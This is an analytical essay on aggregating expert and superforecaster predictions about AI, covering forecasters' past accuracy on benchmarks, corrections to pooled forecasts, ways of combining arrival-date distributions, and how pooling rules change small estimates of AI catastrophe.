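
### How accurate have AI forecasters been?

Short-run questions are the only available test of whether AI experts share a mistake. The Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, included 172 questions, 38 of which had resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both experts and superforecasters underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probabilities they assigned to the actual outcomes on three language-model tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

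| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

All eight forecasts are below 50%, and no multiplier can raise them above 50%, so sharpening would have made them all worse. If we score them as yes-or-no questions, the experts' average Brier score is 0.58 and the superforecasters' is 0.82. Doubling the log-odds worsens these scores to 0.76 and 0.96. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

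The strength of this evidence of a shared mistake depends on how independent the four questions were. If the figures are the probabilities forecasters gave to progress at least as fast as what happened, a calibrated forecaster's would average 50% over many questions. On four independent questions, a calibrated forecaster's average would be as low as the experts' about 4% of the time, and as low as the superforecasters' about 0.1% of the time. But the questions weren't independent, since a single surprise about language models could explain most of the results. If the four count as only one question, the chances rise to 25% and 10%.

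Forecasters erred in the opposite direction on climate technology, expecting too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts in both fields expected faster progress than superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. The AI experts' better forecasts may therefore be partly due to a general optimism among experts about their own technologies.

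Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public did much worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

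The pooled median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. It may have slightly outperformed a rule that predicts no change, but it didn't beat a rule that extends the current trend. Both rules beat the individual forecasters, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Organisers of AI surveys could publish a trend forecast next to each pooled forecast, so that readers can later see whether the experts were more accurate.

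AI Digest's 2025 survey tested a different crowd over a shorter period. Epoch AI counts 421 respondents, mostly people early in their careers, half of whom expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 were mostly close:

| | Latest value given in the original survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
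| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The revenue forecast shows how a survey can create a shared error. The organisers gave every respondent a starting figure of $4.7 billion, based on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that revenue had reached about $6.4 billion by the end of that year. The median forecast implied growth of 3.4 times, which would have produced $21.8 billion from Epoch AI's figure. The outdated figure may explain about 40% of the shortfall. The rest arose because revenue grew about 4.8 times in a single year,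 which few respondents expected.

The survey also asked how likely OpenAI was to raise the risk level it assigned to its models in several areas. The medians were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three levels. Doubling the log-odds improves the first two forecasts, but it lowers the third to 16%, and the average Brier score worsens from 0.26 to 0.29. Three questions are too few to judge sharpening in general, but they show that the loss from sharpening one forecast on the wrong side of 50% can exceed the gains from sharpening two others.

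LEAP's experts have also been too cautious about benchmarks. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, their median forecast for the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems, was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader commented that the set contained only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five and the previous best models one each. The test is therefore a noisy measure of ability, but the 2026 question will still resolve at 33% or higher.

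In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 wave, the median expert expected METR's record at an 80% success rate to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5 hours. With the Mythos result in May, more than four fifths of the rise the experts expected by December had happened before the survey closed.

### Correcting the direction of an error

A formula with a second term could correct forecasts that are consistently too low:

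corrected log-odds = a × (pooled log-odds) + s

Here a is the multiplier and s is a shift, which can move a forecast from one side of 50% to the other. A shift of 1 turns 24.6% into 47% and 9.7% into 23%. Baron and colleagues mention that other researchers have used such a term, but they left it out because "yes" and "no" were interchangeable in many of their questions. For example, if a question asks which of two parties will win an election, we have no reason to expect people to overrate the party listed first. Organisers can give AI questions a consistent direction by wording each one so that "yes" means faster progress.

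The outcomes so far weakly suggest a positive shift. On ten questions about AI capabilities (four from the Persuasion Tournament, five from AI Digest, and the programming test), forecasters underestimated progress on nine, two of them very narrowly. If the questions were independent and errors were equally likely in either direction, nine or more underestimates would occur about 1% of the time. But scores on many of these benchmarks rise together when a better model appears, and the institute had reason to highlight results that surprised its forecasters.

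Measuring the shift accurately would take many more questions. The four outcomes in the Persuasion Tournament can't determine it, because all four events happened, so a larger shift always improves the score. With 15 independent questions on which the pool gives about 30%, the shift's standard error would be about 0.56. If the estimate were 0.5, the 95% interval would run from −0.6 to 1.6, and a 20% forecast could be corrected to anything from 12% to 55%.

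A larger worry is that people who underestimated AI in 2022 have since seen the results and may already have raised their forecasts. Applying a correction from 2022 to their new forecasts would then correct the same error twice. AI Digest's respondents nearly matched the outcomes on RE-Bench and FrontierMath and overestimated the one on SWE-Bench Verified, so a large upward correction would have made all three forecasts worse. The correction needed also seems to depend on the subject, as the climate forecasts and the overestimate of public concern about technology show. An analyst would have to keep re-estimating it from recent questions of the same kind.

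### From short-run to long-run questions

Some lessons from short-run questions probably apply to long-run ones. Averaging reduces the noise in individual forecasts whatever the date of the event. Overconfidence also seems fairly general, since in Tetlock's study of political experts, calibration on short-term questions correlated with calibration on longer-term ones. If an expert's 90% ranges for next year's benchmarks contain the true value only half the time, their ranges for 2045 are probably too narrow as well.

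It is much less clear whether accurate short-run forecasters hold better views about the long run. In the Persuasion Tournament, short-run accuracy was almost uncorrelated with participants' estimates of each long-term risk. The tournament could have missed a modest relationship, because 38 questions measure a person's skill imprecisely. But even a strong correlation would show only that the better short-run forecasters tended to give higher or lower estimates, which could still be wrong.

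The AI Digest survey produced a similar result. The AI Futures Project observes that respondents were about right on benchmarks and gave a median date of 2030 for human-level machine intelligence, which would "naively" suggest that AI is on track for 2030. But it also reports that respondents who expected it after 2030 performed about as well as those who expected it sooner. According to Epoch AI, those with later dates did very slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

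One explanation is that benchmark questions often don't cover what people disagree about. Two forecasters can expect the same test scores next year and still differ by decades on full automation, because one thinks high scores translate quickly into useful work and the other doesn't. Epoch AI identifies this as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, who had fairly short timelines, and Ege Erdil, who had argued for timelines of several decades. Questions about revenue, hiring or how much work companies hand over to AI would test that disagreement more directly. Of these, the 2025 survey covered only revenue, which grew faster than the median respondent expected, even though the group had short timelines.

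Short-run results therefore give a reasonable basis for widening experts' ranges and for correcting forecasts about the next year or two. They don't yet justify applying a fixed multiplier or shift to forecasts for the 2040s. An organiser who applies one anyway should also publish the uncorrected pool, so readers can see how much the correction changed the result.

The Persuasion Tournament's next group of questions resolves in 2030 and will extend the test to eight years. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. Under the logarithmic score, a "yes" would put the experts ahead by 2.2, while a "no" would put the superforecasters ahead by 0.08. Twenty-six such questions would have to resolve "no" to offset one "yes".

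## How should forecasts of arrival dates be combined?

Forecasting whether something will happen by 2030 takes one probability, but forecasting when AI will be able to do all human work takes a timeline distribution, which gives a probability for every possible deadline. Plotted against the deadline, the probability can only rise or stay flat, because anything that has happened by 2040 has also happened by 2050.

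Two people can agree on the year by which a milestone has a 50% chance of arriving, yet disagree about the chances that it arrives much earlier or later. For example, one may be almost certain that it will arrive between 2045 and 2055, while the other may see a 20% chance that it arrives before 2030 and a 20% chance that it takes until after 2100.

### From three answers to a curve

Nobody can state a probability for every year, so surveys ask for a few points and fill in the rest. In the 2023 Expert Survey, Grace and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of two formats. People in the fixed-years format gave the probability that a milestone would be feasible within, say, 10, 20 and 50 years. People in the fixed-probabilities format gave the number of years until the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Adamczewski lists the median answers to the survey's two questions about all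 human work:

| | Machines can do every task | Machines can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 10% |
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |

Grace and colleagues then fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three answers. Gamma distributions start at the present and have a long tail into the future. Each curve is set by only two numbers, so it usually can't match all three answers. Suppose someone says 40, 70 and 100 years, the median answers for occupations. The gamma curve that matches the 40 and the 70 doesn't reach 90% until year 112, rather than year 100.

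Some of the real fits were much worse. The fitting procedure minimised the squared difference between probabilities, which treats a miss of five points the same at 99% as at 50%. As a result, it often matched two of a person's answers but not the third. In one of Adamczewski's examples, the respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years and the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which multiplies the odds by several hundred. He judges that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. Yet when he replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through all three points, the pooled curve hardly changed. Most of the original fits were acceptable, though he doesn't fully understand why the bad ones made so little difference.

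Gamma curves also always reach 100% in the end, so they can't represent someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that the milestone will never arrive.

LEAP usually asks for the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of a quantity. Murphy and colleagues fit a gamma curve if the quantity has a limit on one side and a beta curve if it has limits on both. Half of each person's probability lies below their 25th percentile or above their 75th, so the curve's formula determines the shape of both tails. Murphy and colleagues warn that their results may be less reliable in the tails. Asking the panel directly for the probability of a very early arrival would be better than reading it from the fitted curve.

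### Average the probabilities or the years?

With a curve for each person, there are two ways to take an average. One is to pick a year and average everybody's probabilities for it, which is the linear pool applied year by year. The other is to pick a probability and average the years in which people's curves reach it:

averaging probabilities: pooled chance by year T = (F₁(T) + F₂(T) + … + Fₙ(T)) / n

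averaging years: pooled year for chance q = (T₁(q) + T₂(q) + … + Tₙ(q)) / n

Fᵢ(T) is person i's probability that the milestone arrives by year T, and Tᵢ(q) is the year in which that person's probability reaches q. Forecasts can be combined by averaging the probabilities Fᵢ(T) for each year T, or by averaging the years Tᵢ(q) for each probability q. Taylor and Meng (2023), in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*, call these vertical and horizontal averaging, after the axes of a chart that plots probability against year.

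Suppose Ana's distribution is normal, with a mean of 2035 and a standard deviation of 5 years. Ben's is also normal, with a mean of 2075 and a standard deviation of 15 years.

| Chance of arrival | Ana | Ben | Averaging probabilities | Averaging years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2031 | 2062 | 2034 | 2047 |
| 50% | 2035 | 2075 | 2045 | 2055 |
| 80% | 2039 | 2088 | 2079 | 2063 |

Both pooled distributions have a mean of 2055, but their shapes are very different. Averaging probabilities keeps the disagreement, with one hump around Ana's dates and another around Ben's. Averaging years produces a single hump between them, which is hard to defend as a summary of their beliefs. It gives a 38% chance of arrival in the 2050s, a decade to which Ana gives about 0.1% and Ben about 11%.

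Averaging quantiles, which here means averaging years, may still predict well if each person's curve is centred on the truth plus some random error, because the errors then partly cancel. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* found that averaging quantiles gave better forecasts of economic growth and inflation. Taylor and Meng report mixed findings for electricity prices and similar accuracy for wave heights. They also cite analyses of many expert-judgement studies in which averaging probabilities was noticeably more accurate, because averaging quantiles made the pooled distribution too narrow. Those studies seem the better guide because they resemble AI surveys more closely than forecasts of next year's inflation do. Taylor and Meng propose a compromise between the two methods, which averages the curves along a slanted line at an angle fitted to past outcomes, but long-range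 AI questions have no past outcomes.

Dates have no upper limit, so very distant answers can also distort an average of years. Among survey respondents asked for the number of years until a 50% chance of full automation of occupations, the median answer was 70 and the mean was about 784,000. If someone gives the milestone only a 60% chance of ever happening, their probability never reaches 80%, so there is no year to average for that threshold.

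The median avoids the choice, because it gives the same curve in both directions. Take any year T and any chance q, and suppose the number of people is odd. The median probability for year T is at least q exactly when more than half of the people have reached q by then. But that is the same as saying that more than half of the years in which people reach q are no later than T, so the median of those years is no later than T either. Adamczewski suspected that this was a theorem but hadn't found a proof. Hora, Fransen and colleagues (2013), in *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions*, had already shown that it holds under certain conditions. (With an even number of people, taking the midpoint of the two middle answers breaks the equivalence. For Ana and Ben alone, the median is just the mean, so the direction matters. In a survey of hundreds the difference is negligible.)

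The year in which the median curve reaches 50% can therefore be calculated much more simply, by taking the median of the forecasters' individual medians. AI Futures Project reports this figure for AI Digest's 2025 survey, and curve fitting cannot improve on it. The figure leaves out how uncertain each forecaster was.

### Personal uncertainty and disagreement

A pooled curve can be wide because each person is unsure or because people disagree. If the pool averages probabilities, the law of total variance separates the two:

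variance of the pooled date = average of the personal variances + variance of the personal means

For Ana and Ben, the average personal variance is (5² + 15²)/2 = 125. Their means are each 20 years from the overall mean of 2055, so the variance between them is 400. Disagreement therefore accounts for 76% of the total variance of 525, and the standard deviation is 23 years. Averaging years would give a standard deviation of 10 and a variance of 100, which leaves out all of the disagreement and some of the personal uncertainty.

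Murphy and colleagues split LEAP's pooled distributions in this way, and the answers to the 2023 survey allow a rough version of the same split for dates. The calculation works better with the logarithm of the number of years, because a few people gave enormous numbers, and it assumes that these logarithms are roughly normally distributed. The range of the middle 70% of answers to the 50% question then measures how much people differ, and the gap between the median answers for 10% and 90% measures how uncertain a typical person is.

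| | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Middle 70% of answers for a 50% chance | 7 to 50 years | 20 to 200 years |
| Variance between people | 0.90 | 1.23 |
| Median answers for 10% and 90% chances | 5 and 50 years | 40 and 100 years |
| Typical personal variance | 0.81 | 0.13 |
| Share due to disagreement | 53% | 91% |

These shares are probably somewhat too high, because a few very uncertain people would raise the average personal variance above the typical one. Even so, the pooled curve for occupations is wide almost entirely because fairly confident researchers disagree with one another, while the curve for tasks is wide partly because individual researchers are unsure.

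If the pooled curve is wide because researchers disagree, they could narrow it by comparing arguments, since at least some of them must be wrong. If it is wide because they all have the same wide curve, discussion will help less, and only new evidence will narrow it much.

The margin of error measures how precisely the sample estimates the average, which is different from either kind of spread. Earlier charts of the survey showed it as a thin band around the pooled curve. Adamczewski points out that a band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the entire chart, and he shades the middle half of the curves instead.

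### The 2023 survey reanalysed

In a reanalysis of the survey (AI Impacts, December 2024), Adamczewski tested how much the headline dates depend on choices like these. He changed the calculation by using the flexible curves, taking the median probability instead of the mean, and combining the questions about tasks and occupations.

| | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, gamma curves, mean probability | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
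| Every occupation, gamma curves, mean probability | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(For the 50% chance on occupations, Grace and colleagues give 2116. The small difference doesn't affect the comparison.)

The year 2843 results from averaging the curves. A mean probability can't reach 80% while more than a fifth of the curves are close to zero, and even for 2500 a substantial minority of the occupation curves are very low. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of curves near 0% and another near 100%, so a mean of about 50% in those years describes the belief of very few respondents.

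On every milestone he examined, the median curve starts below the mean curve and later overtakes it, so the median makes the pool look more confident. His combined curve takes 55 years to climb from 20% to 80%. The mean curve for tasks alone takes 79 years, even though it leaves out the people who gave the latest dates. Greater agreement among respondents can't explain the narrowing, because for 2103, when the median reaches 80%, the middle half of respondents still range from 25% to 100%.

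Adamczewski says that his confidence that the median is an improvement is "very low" and that he chose it for convenience. The median with a shaded range seems a good way to describe opinion, because it shows the typical researcher's view and the disagreement separately. For prediction, there is a better case for the mean probability, because it keeps some weight on early and late dates that a large minority considers likely.

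The log-odds pool failed on these data for a reason specific to timelines. A fitted curve approaches 0 and 1 even if researchers ask people not to answer 0% or 100%. For almost any year, many of the fitted curves were so close to 0 or 1 that the pool became exactly 0 or 1.

A single fitted curve can shift the pooled forecast a lot even if it never reaches exactly 0 or 1. Suppose 99 people put the chance of arrival by some year at 50%, and the hundredth person's fitted curve gives 10⁻¹⁸. The log-odds pool is then 40% instead of 50%, because of a number the hundredth person never stated. Near-certainty of arrival has a larger effect, because computers store numbers near 1 much less precisely than numbers near 0. A chance of 1 − 10⁻¹⁸ gets rounded to exactly 1, which makes the pool 100%.

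Adamczewski found that the log-odds pool roughly matches the mean probability if all values below about 10% are raised to 10% and all values above about 90% are lowered to 90%. He considers this extreme trimming, since the survey itself asked people for the years in which they would give chances of 10% and 90%.

Combining the two questions changed his headline date more than the choice of curve did. He gave each question equal weight, although more than twice as many people had answered the one about tasks. He argues that most readers will remember only one date, and that publishing two lets them choose which. Among 20 works citing the survey, he found seven that reported a date for all human work. Six gave only the date for tasks, and one also gave the much later date for occupations.

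### How the wording moves the dates

Combining answers to the questions about tasks and occupations makes sense only if both questions are about the same thing. Occupations consist of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every occupation too. The forecast date for occupations should then be about the same as the date for tasks, or earlier. In the surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023, the date for occupations was more than 60 years later.

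Grace and colleagues don't know why people gave later dates for occupations than for tasks. The question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, and the one about occupations didn't. Before giving a date for all occupations, people also had to estimate dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation that they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a specific job that is hard to automate may well lead people to give a later date for all occupations.

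Survey respondents also estimated how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it. Extrapolating from their answers gave a median of 19 years, compared with 24 years from the direct question about tasks and 93 from the one about occupations.

The two answer formats produce another large gap. For machines doing every task, the pooled chance reached 50% after 34 years in the fixed-years format and after 17 years in the fixed-probabilities format. The question about retail salespeople shows the same effect. When people were asked for the chance that machines could do the job by 2043, the median answer was 50%. When people were asked for the year in which the chance would reach 50%, about 85% gave 2043 or earlier.

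Changes in wording can also affect skilled forecasters' answers. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, superforecasters in the 2022 Persuasion Tournament gave a 50% chance that "advanced AI" would exist by 2060. In a follow-up survey with a different definition, they gave artificial general intelligence a 13% chance by 2070. The definitions differ in substance, so wording alone doesn't explain the gap, but readers would get very different impressions of the group's views depending on which number they saw.

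Surveying more people doesn't average these effects out, because a format shifts everyone who receives it in the same direction. Random assignment lets researchers measure the gap between 17 and 34 years quite well, but not tell which figure is closer to what people believe, or to the truth. Adamczewski mentions the view that expert opinion on the question is undefined or unstable, and that some of the apparent disagreement between respondents comes from the wording. Pooling the formats, as he and Grace et al. do, gives a compromise figure that depends on how many people received each format.

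### The dates from 2026

The answers in Adamczewski's analysis date from October 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in LEAP's survey of April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median expert's date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

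The dates are conditional on arrival before 2100, so 2050 isn't the year in which the experts' overall chance reaches 50%. Treating the median answers as if they came from one person, the overall chances are:

| By the end of | If it happens before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

Splitting the question in two lets people say that the milestone may not arrive this century. It also keeps every date between 2026 and 2100, so one extremely late date can't distort the average. But a headline of "2050" leaves out the one-in-five chance that the milestone doesn't arrive this century. When that is included, the overall chance of arrival passes 50% at around 2057.

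The superforecasters' 2047 and the 2047 for tasks in the 2023 survey are dates for different milestones, so the match doesn't show that nothing changed in between. LEAP's definition covers only 90% of the tasks in each non-physical occupation and allows AI to cost up to five times as much as people, while the 2023 question covered every task, including physical ones, and required machines to be cheaper. These differences make LEAP's milestone easier to reach. But LEAP also requires a commercial product and a majority vote of the panel, whereas the 2023 survey told people to consider only whether the technology was feasible. No one has measured how many years each difference adds or subtracts. Even the institute's own announcement describes the milestone in two ways, since a footnote refers to beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks.

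LEAP's dates also came before the revisions of November 2026. Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that, in that month, some experts were saying superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027.

The same LEAP survey also asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that would take a human expert at least eight hours. The median date was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. Questions this specific leave less room for interpretation, and their outcomes will be known much sooner.

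### What the hierarchical model would need

Satopää's model tracks one crowd belief for each question. A timeline would need one for every target year, and fitting these separately could produce an impossible result. If noise put the estimated chance of arrival by the end of 2040 at 45% and by the end of 2041 at 43%, the chance of arrival during 2041 would be −2%.

A formula for the whole curve would prevent this. One simple choice is

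log-odds of arrival within h years = s × ln(h/m)

where m is the number of years until the chance reaches 50% and s is the steepness of the curve. With m = 20 and s = 1.5, the chance is 26% within 10 years, 50% within 20 and 74% within 40. The probabilities always rise with the year as long as s is positive, and the filter has to track only m and s instead of dozens of separate beliefs. A third number could cap the curve below 100%, to allow for the possibility that the milestone never arrives.

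The model's noise term would also have to allow for correlated errors, since someone who gives too high a probability for 2040 probably does so for 2050 too. If the model treated three answers from one person as independent, it would count that person as nearly three people. The model would also need a term for the question format, since the fixed-years format raised m from 17 to 34.

The Expert Survey asks about a fixed number of years from the survey date, so "within 20 years" meant by 2036 in the first wave and by 2043 in the third. Comparing the raw answers would mix changes of opinion with changes of deadline. Adamczewski gives this as one reason for fitting full curves, which let a researcher read off the chance for the same calendar year in each wave.

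| Year in which the pooled chance reaches 50% | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Every occupation | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |

The forecast date for tasks moved by one year over six years, then by 13 years in little more than a year. The date for occupations moved 28 years later, then 48 years earlier. A filter would have to estimate the size of ordinary shocks from these few, very unequal changes.

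The model's daily drift would also work badly. The chance that a milestone arrives by a fixed year should fall while it has yet to arrive, but the drift Satopää and colleagues expected would raise a belief of 60%.

Calibration is even harder to assess. A single arrival date settles the forecasts for every target year, so dividing a timeline into 50 target years still yields only one independent outcome. An analyst needs many milestones to learn whether researchers' curves are too wide or too late. The 39 narrower tasks in the 2023 survey are the most promising source. Researchers gave all but six of them at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years, so many of these forecasts could be tested by 2033 if the organisers agreed on how to judge them.

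### Sharpening can't move the median year

If an analyst decides that a pooled timeline is underconfident and doubles the log-odds of arrival by each year, the median year does not change, because the log-odds are zero when the chance is 50%. The chance of arrival by any earlier year falls, and the chance by any later year rises.

| | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adamczewski's combined curve | 20% | 50% | 80% |
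| With log-odds doubled | 6% | 50% | 94% |

If the log-odds rise steadily between these points, the sharpened curve reaches 20% in about 2060 and 80% in 2088, so the interval between them shrinks from 55 years to about 28. A bias factor in the model has the same kind of effect, since it multiplies s and leaves m unchanged. An underconfident group would have a flatter curve than the crowd belief but the same median year.

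Sharpening a combined timeline adds confidence in a date that may depend on how the question was worded. The combined date of 2073 is a compromise between 2047, from the question about tasks, and 2110, from the other question. If the answers to the question about tasks were closer to the truth, the chance of arrival by 2048 should be about 50%, but doubling the log-odds would cut it from 20% to 6%.

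Only a shift can correct a timeline that is too late or too early. Adding 1 to each year's log-odds would move the median of the combined curve from 2073 to about 2055, but we can't tell from the short-run results on AI benchmarks how large the shift should be.

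## How should small probabilities of catastrophe be combined?

For one pair of forecasts about AI and human survival, linear pooling gives 10% and log-odds pooling gives 2%. Forecasts of an "AI catastrophe" also need careful interpretation, because the term can mean anything from 50 deaths to human extinction.

### Which catastrophe, and by when?

In the 2023 Expert Survey, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist at some point and to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity. The median for the worst, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", was 5%, and the mean was 9%. The question had no deadline, and respondents had to decide for themselves what besides extinction would count as extremely bad.

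The organisers of the 2022 Persuasion Tournament used a stricter definition, under which AI had to cause extinction or reduce the population below 5,000 by 2100. Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives medians of 0.38% for 88 superforecasters and 3% for 29 AI experts. The experts' median is imprecise because the group was small. Grace and colleagues give its 95% confidence interval as 0.49% to 10%, compared with 0.10% to 0.75% for the superforecasters.

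In April and May 2023 the institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes its 22 participants: 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts concerned about AI. They forecast the probability of an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below one million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

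The newest expert estimates come from LEAP's ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives forecasts for a large catastrophe and for a far milder "major harm event".

| Forecasts | Event | Deadline | Medians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert Survey, 2023 | "Extremely bad" long-run outcome, if high-level machine intelligence exists | None | AI researchers 5% |
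| Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | AI causes extinction or a population below 5,000 | 2100 | Superforecasters 0.38%, AI experts 3% |
| Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | AI kills more than 10% of humans within five years | 2100 | Superforecasters 2.13%, AI experts 12% |
| Adversarial collaboration, 2023 | AI causes extinction or permanent collapse | 2100 | Sceptics 0.12%, concerned experts 20% |
| LEAP, 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of humans within five years | 2100 | Experts 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
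| LEAP, 2026 | AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 2050 | Experts 62%, superforecasters 70%, public 35% |

The 62% and the 5% are consistent because the events differ so much in scale. Killing a tenth of humanity means about 800 million deaths, 16 million times the 50 needed for LEAP's harm event.

LEAP's figures for the larger catastrophe depend on how fast AI progresses by 2030. Combining them into an overall figure would require a probability for each scenario, but LEAP asked for predicted vote shares instead. If the risk under moderate progress falls between the risks under slow and rapid progress, the experts' overall figure should lie between 2% and 10%.

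A study of 272 experts produced much higher estimates for a much shorter period. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports that the experts judged each of 24 AI risks more than 5% likely to cause catastrophic outcomes. If the risks were independent, the chance of one or more catastrophes would be at least 71%. According to MIT FutureTech, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm for 2025 to 2030, and the published figures are simple averages of their points. LEAP's median expert puts the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% with slow progress and 1% with rapid progress.

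"Catastrophic" may mean different things in the two studies, but the pooling rule probably also contributes to the difference in their results. If nine experts put no points on catastrophe and the tenth puts 50 out of 100 there, the average is 5% and the median is zero.

### How wording moves small probabilities

Grace and colleagues gave each researcher one of three further questions. One was about the chance that AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Another covered only cases in which humans had been unable to control AI. The median answer was 10% for the narrower question and 5% for the broader one, even though the narrower event can't be more likely.

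The difference in opinion was smaller than those medians suggest. The share of people who gave at least 10% was 51% for the narrower question and 47% for the broader one. Because people favour round numbers, a few respondents can move the median from 5% to 10%. The median can also stay the same when the answers change. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median for "extremely bad" outcomes stayed at 5%, although the mean fell from 14% to 9% and the share who gave at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%.

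Members of the public can give very different answers when the number format changes. Bouchard describes a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute in which the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages. When they answered as "1 in X", after seeing examples such as the odds of a lightning strike, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller. Pooling the two medians with equal weights gives 2.5% with the linear pool and 0.006% with the log-odds pool, and neither is a sensible summary of what the public believes.

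It is unclear how far this applies to experts. In the discussion below the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, an employee of the institute argued that most experts already had considered views and that superforecasters are used to thinking in probabilities. A reader replied that the effect could be a thousandfold smaller for these groups and still change the risk estimates enormously. Grace and colleagues found that people who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities, whereas they should have given lower ones if unfamiliarity with tiny probabilities were inflating the answers. This is only weak, indirect evidence against the effect, because worry about AI may be what led those people to think about it. A direct test would randomly assign experts to the two formats.

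### How far the rule decides the answer

The table below shows pairs of group medians pooled with equal weights. The forecasts over 1,000 years also come from the adversarial collaboration and cover a broader set of bad outcomes.

| Event | Medians | Linear pool | Log-odds pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or permanent collapse by 2100 | 0.12%, 20% | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38%, 3% | 1.7% | 1.1% |
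| More than 10% of humans die, by 2100 | 2.13%, 12% | 7.1% | 5.2% |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30%, 40% | 35% | 35% |
| Major harm event by 2050 | 62%, 70% | 66% | 66% |

When both probabilities are small, the gap between the rules depends on the ratio of the forecasts. Call the lower one a and the higher one ra. The linear pool is a(1 + r)/2, and the log-odds pool is close to the geometric mean, a√r. Dividing one by the other gives

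linear pool / log-odds pool ≈ (√r + 1/√r) / 2

The arithmetic mean of two forecasts is about 1.7 times their geometric mean when the forecasts differ by a factor of 10, 5 times when they differ by a factor of 100, and 50 times when they differ by a factor of 10,000.

The rules also differ in whose number matters. Suppose the concerned experts stay at 20% and the sceptics change their answer:

| Sceptics' forecast | Linear pool | Log-odds pool |
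|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.5% | 4.8% |
| 0.12% | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| 0.0001% | 10.0% | 0.05% |

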